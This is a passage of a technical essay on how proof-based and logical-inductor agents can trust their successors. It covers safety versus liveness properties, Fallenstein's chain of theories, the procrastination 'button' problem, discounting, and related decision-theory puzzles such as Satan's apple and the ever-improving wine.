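The self-trust theorem covers the market's beliefs on any later day f(n) but not its beliefs in the limit. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether some inductor over PA could also satisfy Pr_n(φ) ≈ E_n(Pr_∞(φ)), where Pr_∞(φ) is the limit of φ's price. PA would first have to prove that this limit exists. It can do so if the inductor's definition includes a clause that sets all prices to 0 forever if a contradiction in PA turns up. The clause never takes effect, but the market gives it positive probability. The price of a trivial truth therefore tends to 1, while the expected value of its limiting price tends to the probability that PA is consistent, which is below 1, so the condition fails. A commenter proposed a different construction and then found that a key step in the proof was false.

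A positive answer would not help the button agents. Their limiting probability of a later press, q, is at least c, so an agent that trusted its limit would still rely on the same mistaken estimate.

Researchers still use logical induction to study trust between reasoners with limited computing power. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as a precise way for such a reasoner to update its confidence, for example in an opponent's cooperation, while it is still searching for proofs. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result under logical uncertainty. According to Abram Demski's mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, he now uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. The post *what comes with cheap math* describes the same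 project as a way to ask when humans can justifiably trust AI.

The button agents are a hard case for this project. A second inductor over PA that observes them will learn, as they do, that no press is coming within any computable number of days. But the logical induction criterion doesn't seem to force it to share their confidence in an eventual press. If the probability it assigns to L_m settles at a low value, it will be closer to the truth than the agents are, but no theorem of PA will ever show either inductor which of them to trust.

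## Goals of avoiding harm and goals of getting something done

In almost every setting so far, adding a deadline has stopped the button agents from putting off the press forever. This is because a missed deadline can be detected at a definite step, whereas no step ever shows that the goal "someone presses the button eventually" has failed. Computer scientists have distinguished these two kinds of requirement since the 1970s because they need different kinds of proof.

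### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport used the term "safety property" for a requirement that something will not happen, and "liveness property" for a requirement that something must happen. In his main example of safety, one process puts messages into a buffer with limited room and another takes them out, and the first must never put a message into a full buffer. A process that never sends any messages satisfies this requirement. His example of liveness is that a program terminates. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

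Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that most people now use. A run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of runs, namely those that meet the requirement. Then:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

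"Someone presses the button" is a liveness property, because a press can still come after a million steps without one. "Someone presses the button by step 100" is a safety property, even though it requires something to happen, because if nobody has pressed the button by then, no later press can satisfy it.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent presses the green button eventually and doesn't touch the red one before that" combines the safety property "no red before green" with the liveness property "green eventually". In general, given a property P, a finite history is called hopeless if no continuation of it satisfies P. The safety property is that the run never becomes hopeless, and the liveness property is that the run either satisfies P or becomes hopeless at some point. A run with both properties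 satisfies P. The second is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation that satisfies it. If the history is already hopeless, any continuation works, and otherwise some continuation satisfies P.

This decomposition doesn't help a designer with the original button. The goal can still be met after any finite history, so the safety part allows every run, and the whole difficulty remains in the liveness part.

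Two liveness goals can also conflict. For example, no run satisfies both "the lamp eventually stays on for good" and "the lamp eventually stays off for good", even though each is still achievable after any finite history. When two safety goals conflict, every run violates at least one of them at some finite step.

According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, such as a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. The button agents in effect use an invariant to argue for a liveness goal. Each agent passes on the condition "there is a proof that a press is still to come", and every step preserves it, but there is no decreasing quantity to guarantee a press.

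### From properties to sentences

Safety and liveness are defined over all possible runs of a system, while a proof-based agent proves sentences about what will happen in its own world. In a computable world, the safety goal "the world is never destroyed" becomes a Π1 sentence, and the liveness goal "someone presses the button" becomes a Σ1 sentence.

The two classifications match only approximately. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, but it has the form "for every request, there is a later step with an answer", which is more complicated than Σ1. A safety goal is Π1 only if a program can recognise a violation. A goal with a deadline is both Π1 and Σ1, because a finite calculation settles it.

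For a Π1 goal, it is enough for an agent to know that its successor's theory is consistent, because a consistent theory that includes PA proves no false Π1 sentences. The agent doesn't need full soundness, which caused the problems in Herreshoff's chain.

### A chain of true theories

Fallenstein described a chain built on this idea, from joint work with Christiano at the December 2013 workshop. T_n is PA plus a single axiom:

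if ψ(n), then T_{n+1} is consistent.

The guard ψ(n) is the one from Herreshoff's chain, except that it concerns contradictions in ZFC instead of ZF. PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so every T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. Logicians had found such chains earlier. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* credits Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman.

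The finite-tower argument used for Herreshoff's chain also shows that T_0 is consistent if ZFC is. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If T_{n+1} were inconsistent, PA could prove this by exhibiting the contradiction, and T_n would then prove that T_{n+1} is both consistent and inconsistent. So if T_n is consistent, T_{n+1} is too.

The theories' soundness then follows immediately. The only axiom that T_n adds to PA is that T_{n+1} is consistent if ψ(n) holds, which is true because T_{n+1} is consistent. The same argument doesn't work for Herreshoff's chain, where each theory has axioms stating that the next theory's theorems are *true*. A proof that all those theories are consistent would not show that these axioms are correct.

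The argument showing that Herreshoff's theories all prove ZF inconsistent fails for Fallenstein's theories. Let A again be the sentence "ψ(n) for every n", which now means that ZFC is consistent. The argument added A to every theory and needed T_0 plus A to trust T_1 plus A. Suppose that T_1 plus A is inconsistent. Then T_1 proves that A is false, and "A is false" is a Σ1 sentence. Herreshoff's T_0 accepts whatever T_1 proves, so it would also prove that A is false. Fallenstein's T_0 cannot do this, because it assumes only that T_1 is consistent, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. In fact, Fallenstein's T_0 neither proves nor refutes the consistency of ZFC.

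If ZFC were inconsistent, the theories would still be sound, but any agent whose number codes a contradiction in ZFC would have only PA to work with and could not approve its successor. Fallenstein's alternative guard, which checks for a contradiction in T_0 itself, avoids this dependence on set theory. If T_0 were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories in the sequence that starts with PA and in which each later theory adds the consistency of the one before. So anyone who believes that all of these theories are consistent can also believe that the chain is consistent.

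The theories get weaker along the chain. T_n proves everything that T_{n+1} proves, and also that T_{n+1} is consistent, which T_{n+1} cannot prove. But their proof-theoretic ordinals, a coarser measure of strength, never increase along the chain and cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal the ordinal of PA, called ε₀. For the usual definition this is correct, since adding true Π1 sentences to PA doesn't change its ordinal. An agent can therefore have an endless line of successors whose theories are, by this measure, as strong as its own.

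### Handing on a safety goal

T_n can prove that every Π1 sentence provable in T_{n+1} is true, because T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, and PA can formalise the argument that a consistent extension of PA proves no false Π1 sentences.

Let G be the sentence "the world is never destroyed". Suppose that agent n takes an action b only if T_n proves "if I take b, then G", and that it has some harmless default for when it finds no proof. It can justify handing over to agent n+1 as follows:

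1. Whatever action b agent n+1 chooses, T_{n+1} proves "if agent n+1 takes b, then G".
2. Whether agent n+1 takes b is a matter of mechanical checking, and G is Π1, so the whole conditional is Π1.
3. T_n proves that T_{n+1} is right about such sentences, so the conditional is true.
4. So G holds whatever agent n+1 does.

Agent n doesn't need to predict what its successor will do, so the successor can be much smarter. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. The number n goes up with each handover, so the agents never run out of theories.

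According to *Vingean Reflection*, most agents with a strict safety goal but without this kind of trust would want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will remain safe. The paper calls this the AI suicide problem. An agent in Fallenstein's chain can carry on, but only by changing its theory at every step. T_n doesn't prove its own consistency, so agent n cannot approve an exact copy of itself, though it can approve the same program with T_{n+1} in place of T_n. The post describes it as undesirable that an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

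Avoiding harm forever is also a goal that an idle machine can achieve. As Alpern and Schneider point out, a safety property can never require that something eventually happen. If the agents' only goal is "never destroy the world", the chain lets them do useful things but gives them no reason to do so.

### Why the chain cannot carry the button

The argument for deferring needs agent n to accept "if T_{n+1} proves L_{n+1}, then L_{n+1}", where L_{n+1} says that some agent after n+1 presses the button. If the agents' searches have limits, L_{n+1} is a Σ1 sentence, and T_n's trust doesn't extend to those. One can prove that it doesn't by looking at a Σ1 sentence that T_n knows to be false:

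1. Let C be "T_{n+1} is inconsistent". T_n refutes C.
2. Suppose that T_n also proved "if T_{n+1} proves C, then C". It could then conclude that T_{n+1} does not prove C.
3. T_{n+1} fails to prove C exactly when adding "T_{n+1} is consistent" to T_{n+1} produces no contradiction.
4. But T_{n+1} with this addition has the same theorems as T_n, and PA can prove that it does.
5. So T_n would have proved its own consistency, and it would be inconsistent.

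Agent n is certain that T_{n+1} is consistent, but it cannot rule out that T_{n+1}, like "PA plus the inconsistency of PA", proves its own inconsistency. More generally, a theorem cited in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* implies that adding true Π1 sentences to PA is never enough to prove that every Σ1 sentence provable in PA is true. Chains of Σ1-sound theories in which each theory proves the next one's Σ1-soundness therefore need axioms more complicated than Π1 sentences.

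The button still gets pressed if Fallenstein's agents follow the usual rule and wait only when they have proved that a later agent will press. Because T_n is sound, a later agent then does press.

An agent can't leave the button to its successor merely because the successor will act on proofs. So even if a smarter successor might find a better way to press the button, agent n has no general argument for letting it try. The Löbian obstacle remains for goals of this kind.

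### Setting a deadline

A designer can try to state the task as a goal that the chain can carry. Suppose that only a press at step 100 or earlier counts. Let D_i be the sentence "some agent after i presses, at step 100 or earlier", and let agent i press exactly when T_i does not prove D_i. "Agent k presses" means that no number codes a certain proof, so it is Π1, and D_i joins at most 100 such sentences with "or". PA can prove that the result is equivalent to a single Π1 sentence, so T_i trusts T_{i+1} about D_{i+1}. The agents then behave as follows:

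1. D_100 is false, because no agent after agent 100 can meet the deadline. PA can refute it, and T_100 is consistent, so T_100 doesn't prove it and agent 100 presses.
2. Now take an agent i before agent 100. Either agent i+1 presses, or T_{i+1} proves D_{i+1}, which is then true. In both cases D_i is true.
3. T_i can carry out the reasoning in line 2, so it proves D_i, and agent i waits.

Agents 0 to 99 wait, and agent 100 presses. Line 2 uses the same reasoning that made the waterfall's agents wait forever, but here its conclusion is true. No agent has to simulate another.

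The deadline changes the agents' goal, though. If the button jams until step 101, agent 101 has no reason to press it, even though pressing it then would satisfy the original goal just as well. An agent with the new goal prefers a 1% chance of a press by step 100 to a certain press at step 101. The agents also have no reason to leave a margin for accidents that their model of the world doesn't include.

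Any particular horizon is also hard to justify. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, object to finite planning horizons as arbitrary parameters that can prevent an agent from behaving optimally. Their example is a simulated insurance company that can keep its capital in cash or invest it in shares. If it invests in shares, it survives all 302 months. Holding cash does better at first but ruins the company in month 273, which an evaluation that stopped after 20 years would miss.

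Zimmermann and colleagues propose dropping the horizon and scoring an action by the probability that the agent will avoid certain bad states forever. For an insurance company with a simple pattern of premiums and claims, this probability has an exact formula, and in one of their examples it is 96%. They call this score "liveness" because it measures survival, but in Lamport's terms, avoiding ruin forever is a safety property. This approach does not help with the button. The agents start in the "not yet pressed" state, and staying there for any finite time does no harm, so it can't be one of the states to avoid. Zimmermann and colleagues say that negative goals should complement positive ones, not replace them.

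### Discounting later steps

Fallenstein and Soares suggest another way to make failure visible, which needs no cut-off date. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step has a weight, with the weights adding up to a finite total. An action's value is the weighted sum of all the utilities that follow it. The agent may take action a in place of the fallback only after proving:

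the weighted sum after a ≥ the weighted sum after the fallback.

Both sides are infinite sums, so this doesn't look like a Π1 sentence. But one can rewrite it with finite sums. For all step numbers M and N:

(the sum for a up to step M) + (all the weights after step M) ≥ (the sum for the fallback up to step N).

The left side is the most that *a* could still achieve, given what has happened up to step M, because no later utility can be above 1. The right side is what the fallback has already secured by step N. The inequality holds for every M and N if *a* is at least as good as the fallback, and fails for some M and N if *a* is worse. As long as the utilities, the weights and the weights' total are all rational numbers that a program can compute, a program can also check each case, so the whole statement is Π1.

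Suppose that pressing the button switches on a lamp for good, that the agent gets utility 1 at every step when the lamp is on, and that the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with a total of 2. Pressing at once, which is also the fallback, is then worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

Pressing one step later is worth half as much, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and never pressing is worth 0.

A proposal to wait violates the inequality when M = 0 and N = 1. The lamp is off at step 0, so waiting is worth at most 1, even if the lamp is on at every later step. Pressing has earned 1 + 1/2 by step 1. The inequality would therefore require 1 ≥ 3/2, which T_n refutes by arithmetic. Since T_n is consistent, it doesn't also prove the inequality, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the agent presses, whatever its successor would have done.

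A gentler discount also works. With weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, pressing at once is worth 100 and waiting one step is worth at most 99. By step 458, pressing at once has already accumulated more than 99, so the check fails there. Without any discount, the weights after step M would have an infinite total, so no comparison over finitely many steps could count against waiting.

Agents that don't use proofs, such as those that use Christiano's probability function or a reflective oracle, also press the button if the weights halve at each step. Waiting is then worth at most half as much as pressing, even if the agent is certain that its successor will press.

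Even with discounting, an agent can leave the task to a successor. Suppose that an agent has only a slow arm, which would press the button at step 3 for a value of 1/4. It could instead build a successor whose fallback is to press at step 2, for a value of 1/2, and which may find something quicker. The successor will depart from its fallback only after proving in T_{n+1} that the alternative is at least as good. That claim is a Π1 sentence, so the first agent, reasoning in T_n, can trust the proof. It can therefore prove that handing over is worth at least 1/2 without knowing what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares say that this yields a general result about self-modification like their earlier one, though they leave out the details. A chain of such agents can thus pursue a goal of getting something done, provided that the goal gives less value to finishing later.

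The numerical version of the goal also resembles a safety property, because a finite part of a run is enough to show that its discounted total is below some value. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) therefore covers discounting in its treatment of safety. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends Alpern and Schneider's theorem from yes-or-no requirements to numerical ones, where a property's value is always the smaller of a safety part and a liveness part. For example, in a system that answers requests, the safety part can check that no response exceeds a time limit, while the liveness part tracks the average response time.

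The penalty for delay also distorts the original goal, which was that someone press the button, no matter when. With weights that halve at each step, a certain press at step 10 is worth 2/1024. An agent would prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of pressing immediately, with no further chance if that fails, because this is worth 2/1000. A weaker discount causes the same problem over longer delays. With a factor of 0.99, a delay of 10 steps reduces the value by less than 10%, but a delay of 1,000 steps reduces it by more than 99.99%. The designer has introduced this impatience for the sake of the proof, whether or not it is reasonable.

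Discounting distorts safety goals even more. In the discussion under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant who thought discounting would probably work asked whether a wonderful human civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died out could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Under discounting, it always can if that time is long enough. If the weights halve at each step, a civilisation that flourishes for 10 steps and then disappears gets 99.9% of the maximum value, so an agent would accept its destruction after step 10 in return for a very small gain now.

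A designer can avoid this by discounting only the task. The agent would have to prove both that an action's discounted value is at least that of the fallback and that the world is not destroyed at any step, however late. Both requirements are Π1, so their conjunction is too, and Fallenstein's chain can handle them together.

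## Satan's apple and the ever-better wine

Philosophers have long studied problems in which each delay or indulgence looks rational but together they lead to disaster, even though nobody in them relies on an unsound theory or reasons about proofs. These problems help show how much of the button agents' failure comes from logic and how much from having no last chance to act.

### A wine that never stops improving

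John Pollock published the simplest of these problems in 1983. As quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), a fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it.

Suppose that drinking the wine on day n is worth n/(n+1), which is 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 99. Never drinking it is worth 0. Whichever day we pick, the next one is better, so there is no best day. Someone who insists on the best option can't pick any day, so they never drink the wine and get 0.

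In *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, Landesman (1995) raises the same problem for altruists. A trust's money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, so the trust can help more people the later it pays out. If the fund grows by 5% a year and the cost of helping one person rises by 2%, the trust can help about 18 times as many people after a century and about 330 times as many after two. The value of waiting has no upper limit, unlike the value of the wine, which never exceeds 1.

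The drinker could also make a new decision every morning. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish a single choice among infinitely many options from an infinite sequence of choices with finitely many options each. The sequence gives the drinker new ways to go wrong. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in purgatory who can spend the next day in hell in return for two extra days in heaven later. He accepts, gets the same offer the next evening, accepts again, and stays in hell forever. They say he goes wrong because he judges each offer by itself and never asks which later offers he will accept.

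Suppose, then, that the drinker knows what she would do on every later day if the bottle were still full. Waiting is better if she would drink on some later day, and worth nothing if she never would. So she should drink on day n if and only if she would drink on no later day, which is the rule of Yablo's list. No pattern of choices satisfies this rule, so no drinker can always predict her later choices correctly and always take the better option.

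Real drinkers must make a mistake on some day. The mistake could be harmless, such as opening the bottle on day 99 when they would otherwise have opened it on day 100. They could also make the same mistake as the button agents and expect every day that they will open the bottle later.

### An apple in infinitely many pieces

Arntzenius and colleagues designed their main puzzle so that the victim foresees everything. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Having to leave is worth −10. So taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking all of them is worth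 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan's argument for taking piece n is this:

1. Suppose Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces. Then she stays in the garden whether or not she takes piece n, and taking it gains her 1/2ⁿ.
2. Suppose she takes infinitely many of the others. Then she has to leave in either case, and taking piece n still gains her 1/2ⁿ.
3. So she does better to take piece n, whatever she does about the rest.

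The argument works for every n, so Eve takes every piece and has to leave.

If Eve must settle on a complete list of pieces at the start, Arntzenius and colleagues think she can reject the conclusion. They compare her to someone choosing an outfit. If there are finitely many outfits and one pair of trousers improves every outfit, then there is a best outfit, and it must include those trousers. Eve can't reason this way because none of her lists is best. Adding a missing piece improves any finite list, but she doesn't have to choose the list that results from making every such improvement. Nearly every finite list is a good choice.

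The case is harder if Satan offers the pieces one at a time, the first after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. Whether Eve should take a piece then depends on how she thinks that choice affects her later ones. If refusing the first piece would make her refuse all the others, and taking it would make her take them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her choice has no influence on later choices, line 3 applies to every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she then ought to take each piece, although she knows that she will lose the garden as a result.

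To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and want only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't change what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and likewise for every other adviser and piece. If he thinks the others reason as he does, his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too. Evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it is evidence of, counts this in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

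Eve can escape if the offers come slowly. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, points out that if she eats one piece after another forever, she never runs out of apple and will never have eaten infinitely many pieces. In a variant, a newcomer to heaven's gates earns one day in heaven for each mark he makes in a notebook, but he has to make the marks in hell. The same strategy doesn't work for him, because if he keeps making marks forever, he never leaves hell.

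### The gap between the limit and never stopping

The wine, the apple and the button have one feature in common. As the agent puts off stopping, the value approaches some limit, but never stopping is worth far less than that limit:

| Course of action | Value | Limit as n grows | Value of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the wine on day n | n/(n+1) | 1 | 0 |
| Take the first n pieces of apple | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 | −9 |
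| Press the button at step n | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this a discontinuity at infinity, which they define for sequences of options that keep getting better, like the wine and the apple. The button has the same gap, but pressing it at step 1,000 is worth no more than pressing it at step 0.

Such a gap can arise even when payoffs are bounded, since all the utilities in Eve's problem lie between −10 and 1. Vann McGee's "airtight Dutch book", which Arntzenius and colleagues retell, needs unlimited stakes. A coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the player can accept any of infinitely many bets. The first wins $3 if tails comes on toss 1 and loses $1 if tails never comes, which has probability 0. The second loses $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21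 on toss 3, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected value, and the total expected gain from the first n bets approaches $2 as n grows. But anyone who takes them all is sure to lose $1. If tails comes on toss 2, for example, the $9 from the second bet doesn't cover the $10 loss on the third. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper bound, which would rule out McGee's bets but not Eve's problem.

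Eve is also vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that she wants to make individually but that together leave her where she began, only poorer. Suppose she starts with a plan to take nothing, and Satan charges her half the value of each piece to add it to the plan. After infinitely many trades, she has paid 1/2 and plans to take everything. She then gladly pays 1 more to cancel the plan. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Eve's preferences are not circular, since each plan has a fixed value for her and taking everything ranks below every finite plan. If she has no good way to avoid the pump, being vulnerable to one seems a poor test of irrationality, at least when the series of trades is infinite.

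### Decisions without a first one

Andrew Bacon's *A Paradox for Supertask Decision Makers* (2011) concerns agents who make infinitely many decisions in a finite time. In Bacon's puzzles, the agent can make any one of the decisions rationally, but not all of them.

We can build an example by running the wine problem backwards. An agent can press a lever at 1:00, 12:30, 12:20, and so on, at 1/n hours past noon for every positive whole number n. Every opportunity has an earlier one, so there is no first. If she first presses at 1/n hours past noon, she gains n/(n+1), so pressing earlier gains her more. Each further press loses her 1. At each moment she knows what she has done so far. If she hasn't pressed yet, she should press now, because waiting can only lower her gain. Otherwise, she shouldn't press again.

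So she should press at a given moment if and only if she has not pressed before, which again is Yablo's rule, with earlier moments in place of later sentences. If she first presses at 1/60 of an hour past noon, she has wrongly passed up infinitely many better chances. If she never presses, she was wrong not to press at every moment. If she presses but there is no first press, every press comes after another, and she loses 1 each time.

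The past determines the right choice at each moment, so her difficulty isn't ignorance. She could still do well overall, since pressing once at one minute past noon yields 60/61. It seems wrong to blame her for failing to make every choice correctly when no course of action would have let her do so.

### What each agent would do with true beliefs

The button agents have an easier problem than Eve or the drinker because an optimal option is available immediately. Suppose each agent knew exactly what every later agent would do. It would press if nobody would press later, and could do either if someone would. "Everyone presses" is therefore a consistent pattern, but "nobody presses" is not, because any agent would then gain by pressing. The agents fail only because they falsely believe that a later agent will press.

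Eve's problem is different. Even if she knows she will take all the later pieces, taking the current one is still better. She can have only true beliefs and make the best available choice each time, and still have to leave the garden. Whether she stays depends on infinitely many choices together, so no single choice decides it.

The drinker who picks a day in advance also has true beliefs, but there is no best day to pick. The button problem becomes like the wine problem if a later press is worth slightly more than an agent's own, because each agent should press if and only if no later agent will.

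Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case that is superficially similar to the button case. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. In the button case, an agent's own press does make a difference if nobody else presses. Fred would have no reason to say "1" now even if he knew that he would say "0" forever.

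### Binding and resolute choice

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve lacks the useful ability to bind herself to a plan. If she could irrevocably commit to taking the first ten pieces and no others, she would get 1023/1024 of the apple and stay in the garden. They say that without this ability, a perfectly rational agent can come to ruin, and that this doesn't count against the decision theory she follows.

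The binding has to be extremely reliable. In an example credited to Jamie Dreier, Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, independently of the others. Over infinitely many pieces, she will slip infinitely often with probability 1, so she has to leave after all. Such slips would help the button agents, however. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of pressing by accident, one of them would almost certainly press the button eventually, and their belief in a later press would be true.

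Meacham doubts that the lack of binding excuses standard decision theory. Its followers foresee the disaster and still make the choices that lead to it, which seems to count against the theory. Meacham also distinguishes binding as an extra option, such as a machine that removes the rest of the apple, from binding as the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower alone doesn't help Eve if she follows the theory, because the theory still recommends taking the eleventh piece when it comes, whatever she planned.

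Defenders of resolute choice want to change this part of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025) describes how Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend sticking to a plan even when another action would fit one's present preferences better. A resolute Eve who plans to take ten pieces would therefore refuse the eleventh. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even if some of the resulting actions do not serve them best. Bratman adds that a planner should consider whether she will later regret having dropped the plan.

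Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a problem for this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone, before you have to drink. Gauthier and McClennen say that you should still drink the toxin if adopting the plan was worthwhile, but many philosophers find this unbelievable. The debate continues, and Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) surveys the arguments that a rational agent can be resolute.

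Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have suggested that such agents may not need resoluteness. Someone who has to finish a memo can always surf the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but must stop at some point. On their view, the larger goal permits the agent to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and the agent only has to use this permission often enough. Tenenbaum developed this into a general theory of instrumental rationality in 2020. The drinker would have to use the permission only once, but Eve would have to use it for all but finitely many pieces, so for her it comes close to a standing plan.

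Neither binding nor resoluteness addresses the cause of the button agents' failure. An agent that had committed to pressing at step 100 would press, whatever it could prove by then about its successors. But people bind themselves when they expect to go wrong otherwise, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The button agent expects waiting to work, so it sees no reason to commit. Its designer can see the danger and impose a commitment, which amounts to setting a deadline.

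### Accepting a good enough plan

For the wine, the obvious remedy is to settle for a good day. Arntzenius and colleagues vaguely advise picking a very large number when the utilities have a least upper bound. Meacham turns this advice into a rule that when no option is best, the agent may take any option whose utility is within 1/10ⁿ of that bound, for some large n. With n = 2, the drinker may choose day 99 or any later day, but not "never".

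Rubio's minimal requirement that any option worse than a forbidden one is also forbidden supports this kind of cut-off. If day 99 isn't good enough, no earlier day is either, so the acceptable days must be all those from some day on. The requirement doesn't determine where the cut-off should be.

The trust is a harder case, because the good it can do has no upper bound. Meacham's rule then accepts any option worth at least 10ⁿ units, again for some large n. But it is hard to see why one threshold should be better than another a thousand times as high. Arntzenius and colleagues prefer to stop asking which choice is rational in such cases and only rank the choices, so that paying out in 200 years is better than in 100.

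A drinker who decides day by day can also apply the idea by opening the bottle once less than 0.01 remains to be gained, which happens on day 100, when she could gain at most another 1/101. Eve could likewise ignore any piece worth less than 1/1,000. She would take nine pieces, worth 511/512 in total, then refuse the tenth, worth 1/1,024, and every piece after it. She needs no binding, because she applies the same rule to each piece. But the rule conflicts with standard decision theory, and it would also make her refuse a million separate tiny gains that would add up.

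Settling for less doesn't help the button agent, because it isn't waiting for something better. Pressing is worth 1, which is good enough, but the agent has also proved that waiting is worth 1.

### Making late events matter little

The gap at infinity disappears if an agent's utility is continuous in time, meaning that for any positive margin, there is a step after which nothing can change the total utility by more than that margin. If the agent also has finitely many options at each step, some plan is best.

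Continuity also makes it safe to check a plan one choice at a time. Suppose that changing a single choice never improves the plan, at any point the agent might reach. Then no other plan beats it:

1. Suppose that another plan were better by some amount d.
2. By continuity, there is a step N after which choices matter by less than d. So an agent that follows the other plan up to step N, and the original plan from then on, still does better than with the original alone.
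3. Now restore the original choice at step N. This loses nothing, because a single departure from the original plan is never an improvement. Then do the same at step N − 1, and so on back to the start.
4. This leaves the original plan, and nothing has been lost on the way, which contradicts line 2.

Game theorists know this as the one-shot deviation principle. "Take every piece" passes the test in line 3 because refusing any one piece only means Eve gets less apple, but she would do far better to take none. This can happen only when the utility is discontinuous. Changing the story so that each piece brings its own share of the penalty, say 10/2ⁿ for piece n, would make the utility continuous. Eve would then lose more than she gained from each piece and would refuse them all.

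The wine needs a smaller change, because an ordinary risk of accidents is enough to create a best day to drink it. Suppose the drinker values the wine as before, but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each night. A plan to drink on day n is then worth n/(n+1) × 0.99ⁿ, which peaks at about 0.82 on days 9 and 10. A risk that fades away is not enough. If the chance of breaking starts at 1% and halves every night, the bottle has about a 98% chance of lasting forever, and there is again no best day.

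Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, gives similar answers for real donors. Moller argues that donors can save more people by waiting if money grows and the cost of saving a life falls, and then asks whether they should therefore wait indefinitely. But easily preventable deaths may largely end within a few centuries, and a trust set to pay out in a thousand years may never reach the needy. A donor may also prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201. Moller doesn't claim these points settle the matter, but they make endless delay much less attractive.

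The button agents benefit in the same way. If the button had a 1% chance of breaking at each step, pressing now would be worth 1 and waiting would be worth at most 0.99, even if the agent were certain to press later as long as the button still worked. An agent that compared these values would press now. The risk of breakage has the same effect as discounting, but the penalty for delay comes from the environment rather than the agent's preferences.

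### Whether infinite problems are unfair tests

Many people dismiss these puzzles because nobody will ever face infinitely many choices. Yudkowsky's post *Trust in Bayes* discusses McGee's bets and objects that such paradoxes usually come from assuming an infinity without justification. Crooked Timber's *Paradoxes and infinity* questions the practical lessons that Arntzenius and colleagues draw from their puzzles. Arntzenius and colleagues regard a ban on infinite cases as a "craven line of retreat", to use only if everything else fails, because it seems arbitrary and doesn't explain what the puzzles have in common.

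The objection is strongest against the apple and Bacon's puzzle, which require someone to *complete* infinitely many decisions. If the universe allows only finitely many, Eve is never expelled from the garden. The wine and button problems require only a future with no known end. The bottle is still full after 50 days, and nobody has pressed the button after 50 steps.

The button agents fail even in a finite future if their model of the world has no last step. If the world ends at step 5,000 and none of them knows it, none of them will have pressed the button by then.

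Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is a finite relative of these puzzles. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. He ends up with $10 million, but in such agony that he would give it all up to escape. His preferences are circular, unlike Eve's.

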